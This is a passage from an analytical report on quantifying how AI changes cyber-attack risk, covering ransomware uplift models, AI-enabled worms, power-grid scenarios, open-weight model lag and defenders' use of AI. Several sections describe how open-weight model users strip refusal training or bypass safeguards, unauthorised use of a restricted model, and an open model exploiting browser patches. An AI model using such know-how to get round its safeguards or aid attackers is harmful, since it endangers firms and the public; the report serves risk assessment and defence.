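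These small drops compound, so if each of the four risk factors drops by 5%, expected harm drops by about 19%. Researchers could remove much of this effect by having the same simulated experts estimate the baseline too, or by asking them how much AI changes each factor rather than for a new value.

### The ransomware example with AI

The published values for ransomware against small and medium firms come from the simulated experts. Multiplying the most likely values gives a simple comparison with the baseline, shown below. The products and ratios are this report's own calculations, and Murray and colleagues do not report them.

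| | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per crew a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Ratio to baseline | 1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The baseline here is $104 million rather than $102 million because Murray and colleagues rounded the damage to $0.8 million. Efficacy uplift at late-2025 capability is 1.7 (11.0 ÷ 6.4) and volume uplift is 1.3.

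The damage figures need an adjustment before they can be compared. The baseline ransom of $165,000 already allows for the 70% of victims who don't pay. The figure with late-2025 AI, $627,000, is the payment from a victim who does pay, and a separate row gives the chance of payment as 34%. Adjusting for that chance gives $211,000 (0.34 × $627,000), which is 28% above the baseline, while the unadjusted figure is nearly four times the baseline. Without this correction, the ratios in the last row would be 3.6 and 8.3 instead of 2.5 and 5.7.

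A smaller distortion comes from the four steps that the researchers never asked about again. The most likely values for these steps still changed, with the chance of finding the important systems, for instance, falling from 85% to 81% and the chance of copying the files out rising from 85% to 91%. The changes probably come from fitting curves to the baseline ranges. They can't reflect an effect of AI, since nobody estimated one for these steps. Together, the changes raise the product by about 5% at late-2025 capability and 6% at saturation. Without them, the ratios would be about 2.4 and 5.3.

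### Why the most likely total hardly moves

Murray and colleagues also report the most likely total from their simulation, which is $103 million a year at late-2025 capability. Its closeness to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the two figures are calculated differently. The baseline is found by multiplying the most likely values of the individual factors, while the simulation multiplies the factors many times and the $103 million is the most likely result. These two methods can give different answers even when the inputs are the same.

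Multiplying the most likely success rate for each step does not always give the most likely overall rate. Suppose there are two steps, and each independently has a 60% chance of a true success rate of 90% and a 40% chance of a true success rate of 30%. Multiplying the most likely rates gives 81%, but both steps have the high rate only 36% of the time. There is a 48% chance that one step has the high rate and the other has the low rate, so the most likely overall rate is 27% (0.9 × 0.3). The average overall rate is 44%. An analyst could therefore report 81%, 27% or 44% from the same information.

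The ransomware scenario has nine steps, and the distributions for several of them extend much further below the most likely value than above it. Multiplying the steps' most likely values gives an 11% overall chance of success, but the most likely overall chance in the simulation is 1.6%.

The number of crews and the damage are skewed the other way, with a small chance of very high values, so the total has a long upper tail. Its 5th percentile is $9 million and its 95th is $1.7 billion. If the total roughly follows a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is bell-shaped, those two values imply a median of about $124 million and a mean of about $450 million. The mode, where the curve peaks, is a poor summary of a distribution this skewed. It would be only about $9 million under the lognormal, so the $103 million that the researchers report probably depends a lot on how they smoothed the simulated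 values.

Expected harm is an average, so analysts should compare the mean with AI to the mean without it. When factors are independent, multiplying their means gives the mean of the product, which isn't true of modes in general. Using rough PERT means, expected harm is about $160 million for the baseline, $400 million with late-2025 AI, and $760 million at saturation. The ratios to the baseline are 2.4 and 4.7, fairly close to those from multiplying the most likely values, although the dollar amounts are much larger.

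For their charts, Murray and colleagues divide the mean with AI by the mean without it. An analyst should also report the 5th and 95th percentiles, because the range matters for any decision that depends on the size of the loss. With late-2025 AI, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th.

The ratio of harm with AI to harm without it should be less uncertain than the total harm. If nobody knows whether there are 5 crews or 40, that uncertainty affects both harms equally and cancels out in the ratio, but only if each simulated draw uses the same number of crews for both cases and then applies AI's effect. Asking experts to estimate that effect as a multiplier on each factor would make this straightforward.

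### Sharing out the increase

Knowing which factor contributes most to the increase would help defenders decide what to work on. Measuring each factor's contribution in dollars is awkward because the answer depends on the order in which the factors change. If late-2025 AI changed only the chance of success, annual harm would rise by $74 million, from $104 million to $179 million. If the other factors had already changed, the same change in the chance of success would raise annual harm by $108 million, from $151 million to $258 million.

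Shapley attribution, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the harm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a factor contributes the same amount whatever the order:

contribution of a factor = ln(value with AI ÷ value without AI)

share = contribution ÷ sum of the absolute contributions × 100%

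The number of crews rises from 10 to 12.0, so it contributes ln(1.20) = 0.18. The contributions of all four factors add up to 0.91, so crews account for 20% of the increase. The most likely values give these shares:

| Factor | Late-2025 AI | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 20% | 33% |
| Attempts per crew | 8% | 13% |
| Chance of success | 59% | 46% |
| Damage per success | 13% | 9% |

The chance of success contributes most at both capability levels. At late-2025 capability, more than a third of its contribution comes from one step, running the crew's own software inside the network. Extra crews become more important at saturation. The second column adds up to 101% because of rounding.

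The choice between modes and means affects this breakdown more than it affected the total. With the rough means, crews account for 34% of the increase at late-2025 capability, and the chance of success accounts for 40%. A police force deciding whether to discourage new crews or help firms harden their networks would get a much less one-sided answer from the means than from the modes.

Murray and colleagues found no factor that was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, though attempts per attacker never came first. According to the simulated experts, attackers lacked the infrastructure for many more attempts and would worry about the police. Some factors had negative shares, at least partly because of the narrow ranges that made total risk appear to fall in two scenarios. Shares can also mislead when the overall change is small, because a factor could account for 80% of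 an increase of only 2%.

### A network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues also propose Bayesian networks, but would use them differently. Their case study is phishing, where AI can make messages more convincing and personal, automate the attackers' infrastructure and increase the number of attacks. It can also help defenders detect them. They recommend breaking a broad concern like this into measurable variables, each with a few possible states, and connecting the variables that influence one another.

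One of their example variables is the quality of the material that AI generates for an attack, which could be "expert-level". A simple version with invented numbers shows how such a network would work. Suppose 30% of AI-written phishing emails are expert-level, and people fall for 10% of those and 4% of the rest. The overall success rate is then 5.8% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4%).

Suppose researchers test 100 emails and find that 60 are of expert quality. The more the original expert knew, the less the 30% estimate should move. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's confidence as a number of past observations. If the expert's estimate counts as 20 emails, 6 of them expert quality, the new estimate is (6 + 60) ÷ (20 + 100) = 55%, and the overall success rate rises to 7.3%. If it counts as 200 emails, 60 of them expert quality, the new estimate is 40% and the success rate rises only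 to 6.4%.

A fully specified network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If someone has fallen for one of the original emails, the chance that it was of expert quality rises from 30% to 52% (0.3 × 10% ÷ 5.8%). Analysts could then use reports of real attacks to revise their estimates of what attackers can do. SaferAI's network can't be used for every inference of this kind. It has enough information to calculate the overall chance of success, but not, for example, how success at one step changes the chance of having succeeded at another.

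The extra flexibility means that someone has to supply many more probabilities. If a variable depends on four others with three states each, the network needs a separate set of probabilities for each of the 81 combinations (3⁴). Murray and colleagues avoided a similar problem by making each risk factor depend on a single benchmark. With two benchmarks and five levels on each, every expert would have had to answer 250 questions instead of 50.

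Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and limited to fairly narrow questions. That seems sensible for phishing, where researchers can measure people's responses to real messages. For espionage by a leading state, most of the probabilities would have to come from experts anyway, and the network would mainly help keep their estimates consistent.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

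One objection to SaferAI's approach is that experts should instead study everything known about a new AI system and estimate the annual damage themselves, with a model as an aid if they want one. Two benchmark scores leave out much of what they would know about the system. Fixed multiplication also does not account for how profit affects the number of attacks, which could rise sharply if attacks pay well, or level off as attackers use up the easiest targets or defenders respond.

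In the ransomware estimates, the number of crews that higher income attracts affects annual harm more than most of the individual steps do. At late-2025 capability, the expected ransom from each attempt rises from about $10,500 to $23,100, or 2.2 times, yet the most likely number of crews rises only from 10 to 12. If the number of crews instead grew in proportion to income per attempt, there would be 22, and the annual harm would be about $473 million instead of $258 million, or 4.5 times the baseline. The true increase in crews could be smaller because, as some of the human experts pointed out, a newcomer still needs a reputation and a way into the business.

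SaferAI's researchers accept that their models are too static. They could add links between factors, but would then have to ask experts how strong each link is, and poor estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out. In their workshops, experts found narrow questions easier to answer. Older research on eliciting probabilities also suggests that breaking a quantity into parts improves estimates, although nobody knows whether that holds for this kind of model.

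They also argue that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. One might think of ransomware against small firms and another of attacks on hospitals, so their estimates would differ even if they agreed about AI. Narrow questions separate misunderstandings from real disagreements. A single total also can't show where the added risk comes from, and finding that out is much of the reason for building a model.

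The critics reply that agreement on narrow questions may only hide the experts' disagreement. If experts give similar answers about each step but would give very different totals, they must disagree about how the steps combine. Multiplying the estimates then imposes the organisers' view on all of them. This is a strong reason not to treat the simulated range as the full uncertainty, because it covers experts' views on the inputs but not doubts about the formula.

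The two methods can check each other. SaferAI's researchers say they would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where their breakdown is unrealistic, but they haven't had the time or money. Suppose the same nine experts gave a median estimate of a tenfold increase when asked directly, but their estimates of the individual factors multiplied to a threefold increase. Asking them to explain the gap would show whether they expected more crews than they had written down or were thinking of a kind of attack that the scenario leaves out.

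## Estimating rare, very costly attacks

Records of ordinary cybercrime are a poor guide to catastrophes because cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous losses account for much of the total. *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme*, a study of extreme incidents by the research firm Cyentia, put the typical loss in ten years of publicly known incidents at about $200,000 and found that a lognormal distribution fitted the losses well.

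The length of a lognormal's tail depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. If σ is 2.6, the average loss is $5.9 million, about 30 times the median, and the costliest 1% of incidents cause 61% of the damage. A sample of 50 incidents has a 60% chance of including none from that 1%.

If σ were 2.3, ordinary losses would look fairly similar, with nine in ten below $3.8 million instead of $5.6 million. But the chance that an incident costs $10 billion or more would fall from 1 in 63,000 to 1 in 780,000. A modest error in fitting ordinary losses can therefore make the estimated chance of a catastrophe wrong by a factor of twelve.

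Some researchers instead fit a power law, in which frequency falls by the same factor each time the size of the loss grows tenfold. If losses ten times as large are a fifth as frequent, they add twice as much to the total damage as the smaller ones. The mean is then infinite, and the average of recorded losses keeps rising as records accumulate. If they are a twentieth as frequent, they add half as much, and the mean is finite.

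Researchers disagree about whether the distribution that best fits cyber losses has a finite or an infinite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* analysed complaints to the French gendarmerie and found a heavy tail with a finite mean, which is necessary for the risk to be insurable. But a worm that hit thousands of firms would probably appear in police files as many separate complaints, if at all. Real losses can't exceed everything people own, so the true mean must be finite. If the heavier tail fits better, though, the true mean depends mostly on the size of the worst possible loss, which past losses don't reveal.

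### Two worms in 17 years

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for GovAI, studies worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines. It bases its estimates on two 2017 attacks. North Korea's WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a researcher activated a kill switch in its code. Russia's NotPetya targeted Ukraine through accounting software, but also spread to international companies with offices there.

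Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure comes mainly from an academic study that found $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms and $7.3 billion at companies further down their supply chains. The study left out Ukrainian firms, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. However, some of the lost revenue probably went to competitors, which would reduce the net loss. A rougher calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's claim gives only $2.6 billion. For WannaCry, they scaled up a £6 million estimate for English hospitals, and they have little confidence in the result.

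The frequency of such attacks is even less certain. Two worms each caused at least $1 billion in damage in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, a rate of about 0.12 a year. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one attack every 70 years to one every 2.4 years. But the two worms weren't independent, because both used hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and leaked in April 2017. If we count the leak as one event, the interval runs from one every 670 years to one every three years.

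If AI doubled the rate from 0.12 to 0.24 worms a year, we would expect four in the next 17 years instead of two, but there would still be a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer. Seeing four or more would be weak evidence of a change, since the chance of that at the old rate is 14%.

Even if we knew the old rate exactly, we would need about 77 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting that it had doubled, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a threefold rise would take about 26 years, and a fivefold rise about nine.

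Counting the tools that such attacks need could give an earlier warning. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to search a Google database of previously unknown flaws that attackers had exploited. The search found about four exploits powerful enough for a major worm from 2020 to 2024, then about five in 2025 alone. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of at least five of the nine falling in 2025 would be about 1%. This evidence is preliminary. Better detection could explain some of the rise, and the count doesn't show that AI was responsible.

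### Why there haven't been more

Halstead and Righetti call these tools "elite exploits". An elite exploit lets an attacker run code on someone else's computer with administrator rights or higher, without the victim clicking on anything. It must also work against more than ten million systems. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one.

The 2017 leak was a kind of natural experiment, since it made elite exploits available to anyone. The two worms followed within about ten weeks, and they are the only major worms since 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use. Lone hackers had regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before email filters and automatic updates made it much harder. This suggests that many people would release a worm if they could, and that a lack of good exploits stops them.

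The leak is also some evidence against this explanation. Lone hackers had the same free exploits as North Korea and Russia, but none released a comparable worm before most users had installed the fix. WannaCry's code also contained serious errors, even though state hackers wrote it. Writing the rest of the worm may therefore be a substantial obstacle for amateurs.

The risk model has separate estimates for the two tasks. For each grade of attacker, from hobbyists at OC1 to leading states at OC5, Halstead and Righetti estimate the chance that its members can build a worm and the chance that at least one of them wants to release it. Multiplying these gives the yearly chance of an attack, p, and the grades combine as follows:

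chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage from the attack

The model covers only the first major worm in a year, because that attack could lead to better defences or to imitators. It also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. Halstead and Righetti's median estimates are:

| Attackers | Estimated number | Can develop elite exploits | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
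|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| OC2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| OC3 | 100 to 1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| OC4 | 10 to 50 | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| OC5 | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% |

These medians give a 4.2% chance of an attack each year, nearly all of it from states. Although many hobbyists and lone professionals may be willing to carry out such an attack, almost none are able to.

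### What wider access to exploits would add

Halstead and Righetti then suppose that a study finds AI lets a quarter of OC2 hackers develop elite exploits within three months. They assume the AI model has no safeguards and anyone can download it. Changing only the OC2 exploit figure in the table to 25% raises the yearly chance of an attack from 4.2% to 5.8%. If AI also did the rest of the work for those hackers, the yearly chance would rise to 25%.

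The researchers think a major worm today could cause $10 billion to $150 billion in damage. At $40 billion per attack, AI would add about $650 million a year in the first case and $8 billion in the second. Their own estimate is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The 90% intervals for the underlying totals span a factor of 10 to 100. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AI that can write elite exploits can also write the rest of a worm. Halstead and Righetti think it probably could, because both tasks depend on general programming ability.

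A more serious problem is that the model treats all the attackers in a grade as equally capable, however many there are. A quarter of OC2 hackers is 2,500 to 25,000 people, compared with a few dozen capable states at most. In the model, a 2% capability (25% × 8%) means a 2% chance that the whole grade can build a worm. But if 100 people wanted to release one, and each had an independent 2% chance of being able to, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them could. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

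They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups gave much higher estimates of organised attackers' willingness to attack than Halstead and Righetti did. For OC3, the median estimate was 60% among experts and 90% among superforecasters, compared with Halstead and Righetti's 4%.

Putting each group's medians into the formula gives a yearly chance of attack, before any new AI, of 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. These figures may not match any individual's view, and only four experts answered these questions. If the yearly chance had been 38% since 2009, the chance of two or fewer major worms would have been only about 1%. The superforecasters' 26% and Halstead and Righetti's 4% both fit the record better.

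An earlier round, with eight experts and 13 superforecasters, asked about the overall risk in 2026 directly. The baseline was a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025, not one without AI:

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, baseline | About 12% | 5% |
| The same, if AI gives OC2 hackers elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
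| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI gives OC2 hackers elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage implausibly high, because past worms imply damage of only about $1 billion a year. They trust the first row more. If a worm of this size causes $10 billion to $100 billion in damage, the experts' baseline chances imply damage of $2.4 billion a year (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion), and the superforecasters' imply $990 million ($110 million to $7.8 billion).

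Very small probabilities partly explain the high totals. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in damage. If we take $3 trillion as typical of that range, this one answer adds $3 billion a year to the total. Few people can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, but the second answer would add only $300 million. The estimated increase from AI, roughly three- to fivefold, may be more reliable than the totals.

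Nobody has run the study that this scenario assumes. Halstead and Righetti cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview produced an exploit that needed no action by the victim and gave full control of the machine. But the exploit worked only against FreeBSD, an operating system with far fewer than ten million users' machines exposed, and an expert team with a large computing budget used the model to produce it. In July 2026, Halstead and Righetti judged that AI had not reached their threshold, but they couldn't rule out that a freely downloadable model at Mythos's level would reach it. The median respondents had not expected AI to reach the threshold before 2029.

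### How insurers model simultaneous losses

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million, and if the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If the only danger is instead a worm with a 1% chance of hitting every customer at once, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, face the same problem on a larger scale because one worm could affect many of their clients.

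Insurers therefore use disaster scenarios to estimate how much they might have to pay at once. Halstead and Righetti describe one that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2019. In the scenario, an employee opens an email attachment infected with a worm, which encrypts computers on the company's network and then sends itself to everyone in the victims' address books.

Lloyd's estimated how many companies in each industry the worm would infect, based on their defences and their history with similar attacks. In most industries, the worm would reach 10% to 20% of an infected company's computers. Lloyd's then totalled the clean-up costs, lost business and ransoms, and used data on trade between industries to estimate the losses of suppliers and customers.

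In the mildest version, the worm infects 250,000 companies and costs the world $85 billion. Lost output and consumption account for $50 billion of this and clean-up for only $8 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on how long companies stay closed. Halstead and Righetti could not tell what Lloyd's assumptions about those closures were based on. In the most severe version, the worm also deletes backups, infects 613,000 companies and costs $193 billion.

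Halstead and Righetti estimated a worst case of about $100 billion for 2017, far less than a simple extrapolation from WannaCry gives. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours, so ten more hours without the kill switch could have meant 78 million infections and $674 billion in damage if losses grew in proportion. That figure is too high because defenders would have disconnected machines, the worm would have started to run out of new targets, and a company that had already shut down would have lost less from each further infection. The $100 billion estimate is close to the mildest Lloyd's scenario, but this agreement is only partly reassuring because Lloyd's assumes about $2,800 in damage per infected computer, while NotPetya cost about $17,000.

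Lloyd's wrote the scenario before language models could give attackers much help, so its figures are closer to a world without AI. To account for AI, an insurer would have to decide which assumptions it changes. For example, if AI helped attackers find exploits for a second operating system, the worm could target 97% of the world's devices instead of 43%. In the Lloyd's scenarios, that change raises the cost from $85 billion to $159 billion.

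The increase in expected harm also depends on how often such an attack happens. Lloyd's describes its scenarios only as unlikely but plausible. If the $85 billion attack happens once in 200 years on average, its expected cost is $425 million a year. If AI makes it happen once in 50 years, the expected cost rises to $1.7 billion a year, even though the worm is no more destructive.

Insurers also have a commercial interest in these estimates. A frightening scenario can help sell policies and justify higher premiums, but an insurer that underestimates the risk may be unable to pay its claims, so it would be wrong to assume that every insurer exaggerates. Publishing the assumptions about closures and indirect losses would make the estimates more credible.

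### A week without power for 100 million people

A catastrophic attack on the power grid would require much more than a good exploit. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage, or about $140 per person per day.

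Van der Merwe describes this as about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. If we multiply the people affected by the days without power, the scenario amounts to 700 million person-days. By that comparison, the most disruptive recorded attack would be about 70,000 person-days, equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

Newer events could narrow that gap. Fortune (2026) reported that a US cyber operation blacked out Caracas in January 2026 while American forces captured Venezuela's president. If three million people lost power for half a day, the outage would total 1.5 million person-days, about 1/470 of van der Merwe's scenario. Such an attack would still not show that criminals could do the same, because the reported attacker was one of the world's most capable states, acting during a military operation.

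Van der Merwe considers two ways to cause the larger blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a blackout that spreads through the grid and then stop operators from restoring power. He finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make either attack easy. The main difficulty is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

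This may seem to conflict with other assessments. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thinks security measures are unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker. It also notes that in another Lloyd's scenario, attackers needed to disable only 10% of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout. According to the blog post *UK Govt. Warns on Growing AI Cyber Threats (2026)*, that 2015 scenario would cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC.

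Both assessments could be right, because breaking into some utilities is easier than keeping power off across a region for a week. Suppose attackers target 100 sites. If ten successes are enough, even a 20% chance at each site makes the attack almost certain to work. If all 100 must succeed, a 90% chance at each site gives only a 0.003% chance overall. These figures assume that success at one site doesn't affect the odds at another, so an exploit for software they all use would change the result. An analyst therefore needs to know how good an AI system is at breaking into one site, how many sites must fail, and what the sites have in common.

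Van der Merwe concludes that AI able to help less skilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would probably pose more serious dangers in other areas first. The most capable states may already be able to launch such an attack, but the threat of retaliation strongly deters them outside open conflict, so making it easier for them would have an unclear effect on the risk. He considers the scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. A $10 billion grid attack appears qualitatively easier, so he suggests it may be more useful for setting capability thresholds.

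### Attacks with no precedent

The United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). As with beginners attacking a uranium processing plant, no ratio can express what AI adds to a baseline of zero, but the true risk may be higher than zero. Twenty years without an attack would still be consistent, at the 95% level, with a yearly rate as high as about 15% (3 ÷ 20). At $100 billion per attack, the expected loss could be anything up to $15 billion a year, which is too wide a range to be useful.

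An analyst can instead estimate the absolute risk from its parts. Suppose that with AI there is a 10% chance that some criminal group could cause a $100 billion blackout, a 10% chance that a capable group would try in a given year, and a 10% chance that the attempt would succeed. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of such a blackout each year and an expected harm of $100 million a year.

Suppose the chance without AI is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and nobody can tell which. AI multiplies the risk by 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, but the marginal risk is about $99 million a year in the first and $99.9 million in the second, so uncertainty about the baseline hardly matters. The estimates for the world with AI matter far more. If each of the three 10% figures could be three times too high or too low, the expected harm could be anywhere from about $4 million to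 $2.7 billion a year.

The same problem applies to worms controlled by AI agents that rewrite their own code as they spread. Halstead and Righetti leave these out of their model, although some of their reviewers thought such worms could cause comparable damage without an elite exploit. WannaCry and NotPetya are weak precedents because their code didn't adapt, and a single kill switch could slow every copy of WannaCry. To estimate the risk, researchers would first need to measure how quickly adaptive worms spread through test networks and how often these worms get past a defence that has already stopped one version.

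## Allowing for safeguards and defenders

SaferAI's ransomware estimate for late-2025 AI was about 2.5 times the $104 million baseline. It assumes that every crew uses AI fully and that no safeguards hinder them, and it does not account for how defenders respond. To estimate the net change in risk, an analyst also needs to know what share of attackers obtain the capability and how AI affects the defences they face.

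### Who can get the capability

Call the share of attackers who obtain the capability the access factor, a. If U is the ratio of harm with full access to baseline harm, then:

harm with AI ÷ baseline harm = 1 + a × (U − 1)

With U at 2.5, giving 30% of crews access raises harm by 45%, compared with 150% if every crew had access. But if those 30% are the busiest crews and cause 60% of the damage, harm rises by 90%, so the access factor should weight attackers by the harm they do. The factor also varies with attackers' skill. An assessment by Britain's NCSC covers skilled groups that can adapt AI models or build their own. A developer's safeguards would do little to stop these groups.

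For a developer-hosted model, the refusal rate in a test is a poor estimate of the access factor, because a refusal prevents harm only if the attacker gives up or settles for something less useful. Analysts also have to check whether a result already accounts for safeguards. AISI switched them off for its Zero Energy test, so that result needs an access factor. The RAND trial left refusals on, so discounting its result for refusals would count them twice.

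Restricting a model to vetted customers lowers the access factor further, but not to zero. In *Who Pays?*, an article for the US think tank CSIS, Surnow mentions reports of unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos despite tight limits on access.

Once a model's weights are released openly, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI points out that this is permanent, and that people with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

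Suppose 10% of ransomware crews can get useful help from a hosted model despite its safeguards, and 1% can get access to a restricted one. If these chances are independent, the access factor is about 11% (1 − 0.90 × 0.99), and AI adds $17 million a year to the harm. Then someone releases an equally capable open-weight model that 60% of crews have the hardware and skill to run. The access factor rises to 64%, and the added harm rises to $99 million a year. The independence assumption matters little here, since the access factor must be between 60% and 71% however much the three groups overlap.

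### How long open-weight models take to catch up

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It tested two leading models and looked for the closed model that each one matched:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Isolated tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
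| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Isolated tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

The lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so it appears to have narrowed. But the headline range of 4 to 7 months leaves out DeepSeek's result on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. DeepSeek did worse on that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, so its lag there was longer than seven months. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

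In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reaches a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3, using a combined cyber score from the research organisation Epoch AI.

The lag also depends on the skill. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model released in July. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, about as far as Opus 4.6, which is five months older. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. With no successes in 41 tasks, its true success rate is probably below about 7%.

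UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off, so they compared what the models can do, not what attackers can get. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The weaker open model may already be the best one available to a criminal whom the hosted services turn away.

Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counted from September 2026, when OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating, that lag would end between January and March 2027. His forecast would still be right if the lag were 15 months. That margin is useful because AISI cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in closed ones.

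In the ransomware example, the lag greatly affects how much harm AI adds in the first year after a closed model's release. AI adds harm at a rate of $17 million a year until an equally capable open model arrives, and $99 million a year afterwards. The first-year total is about $72 million if the lag is four months, $51 million if it is seven and $31 million if it is ten. These figures assume that defenders do nothing with the extra time.

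### Finding flaws before attackers do

Restricted release is mainly meant to let defenders use that time. According to Surnow, Anthropic limited Mythos to about 50 organisations for the first two months, then to about 200. Anthropic reported that large technology companies were finding previously unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before and had found more than 10,000 within a month. In Britain, the NCSC's Chichester told Expert Insights that government teams were finding flaws that would once have taken them weeks or months to find.

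A five- to tenfold increase is more informative than a count because it compares the result with earlier work. But the companies may have assigned more people to the search once they had Mythos, and Surnow doesn't report how many of the flaws were fixed. OpenAI's figure of 588 previously unknown Linux flaws, from its restricted GPT-6 Cyber model, also comes without a count of completed fixes. Both sets of results are good evidence that AI helps defenders search for flaws, but they don't show how much safer anyone became.

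Analysts would also need to know how many flaws remain. They could estimate this by having two teams search the same software independently. If one finds 500 flaws, the other finds 400, and 50 are on both lists, there are probably about 4,000 in total (500 × 400 ÷ 50). Two teams using the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a theoretical result by Garfinkel and Dafoe about what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding a system's flaws. At low levels of investment, extra effort mostly helps attackers, because defenders are unlikely to have found the same flaws. At high levels, it helps defenders, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and they can eventually find nearly all of them.

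A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers find each one with probability x, and defenders independently find and fix each one with the same probability. Attackers then have 100 × x × (1 − x) usable flaws. But a fix protects a firm only if the firm installs it. If the firm installs a share i of the fixes, the number of usable flaws becomes:

usable flaws = 100 × x × (1 − i × x)

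| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Firm installs every fix | Firm installs 30% of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 43 |
| 90% | 9 | 66 |

Better searching by both sides eventually protects the first firm but keeps making things worse for the second. In this model, more searching never helps a firm that installs fewer than half of the fixes. Real systems also change, and Murphy and Stone note that new features and even security fixes can introduce new flaws.

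### Fixes that arrive too late

A published fix can also help attackers by showing them what was wrong. Browser makers often publish a fix in the source code before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to attack Firefox. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have copied files from the computer of a user who visited the attacker's page.

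Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the model worked without human help in an offline test environment, and that the researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every browser is at similar risk. But GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so no hosted service could have blocked the work. Even users who install every update immediately would have been exposed.

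For most software, firms have some time between the release of a fix and the first working attack. Surnow reports that the time from a flaw's disclosure to its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. That fall may be overstated. If the 2026 figure covers flaws disclosed that year, it leaves out any that attackers will first use in 2027 or later, so the average is bound to be short.

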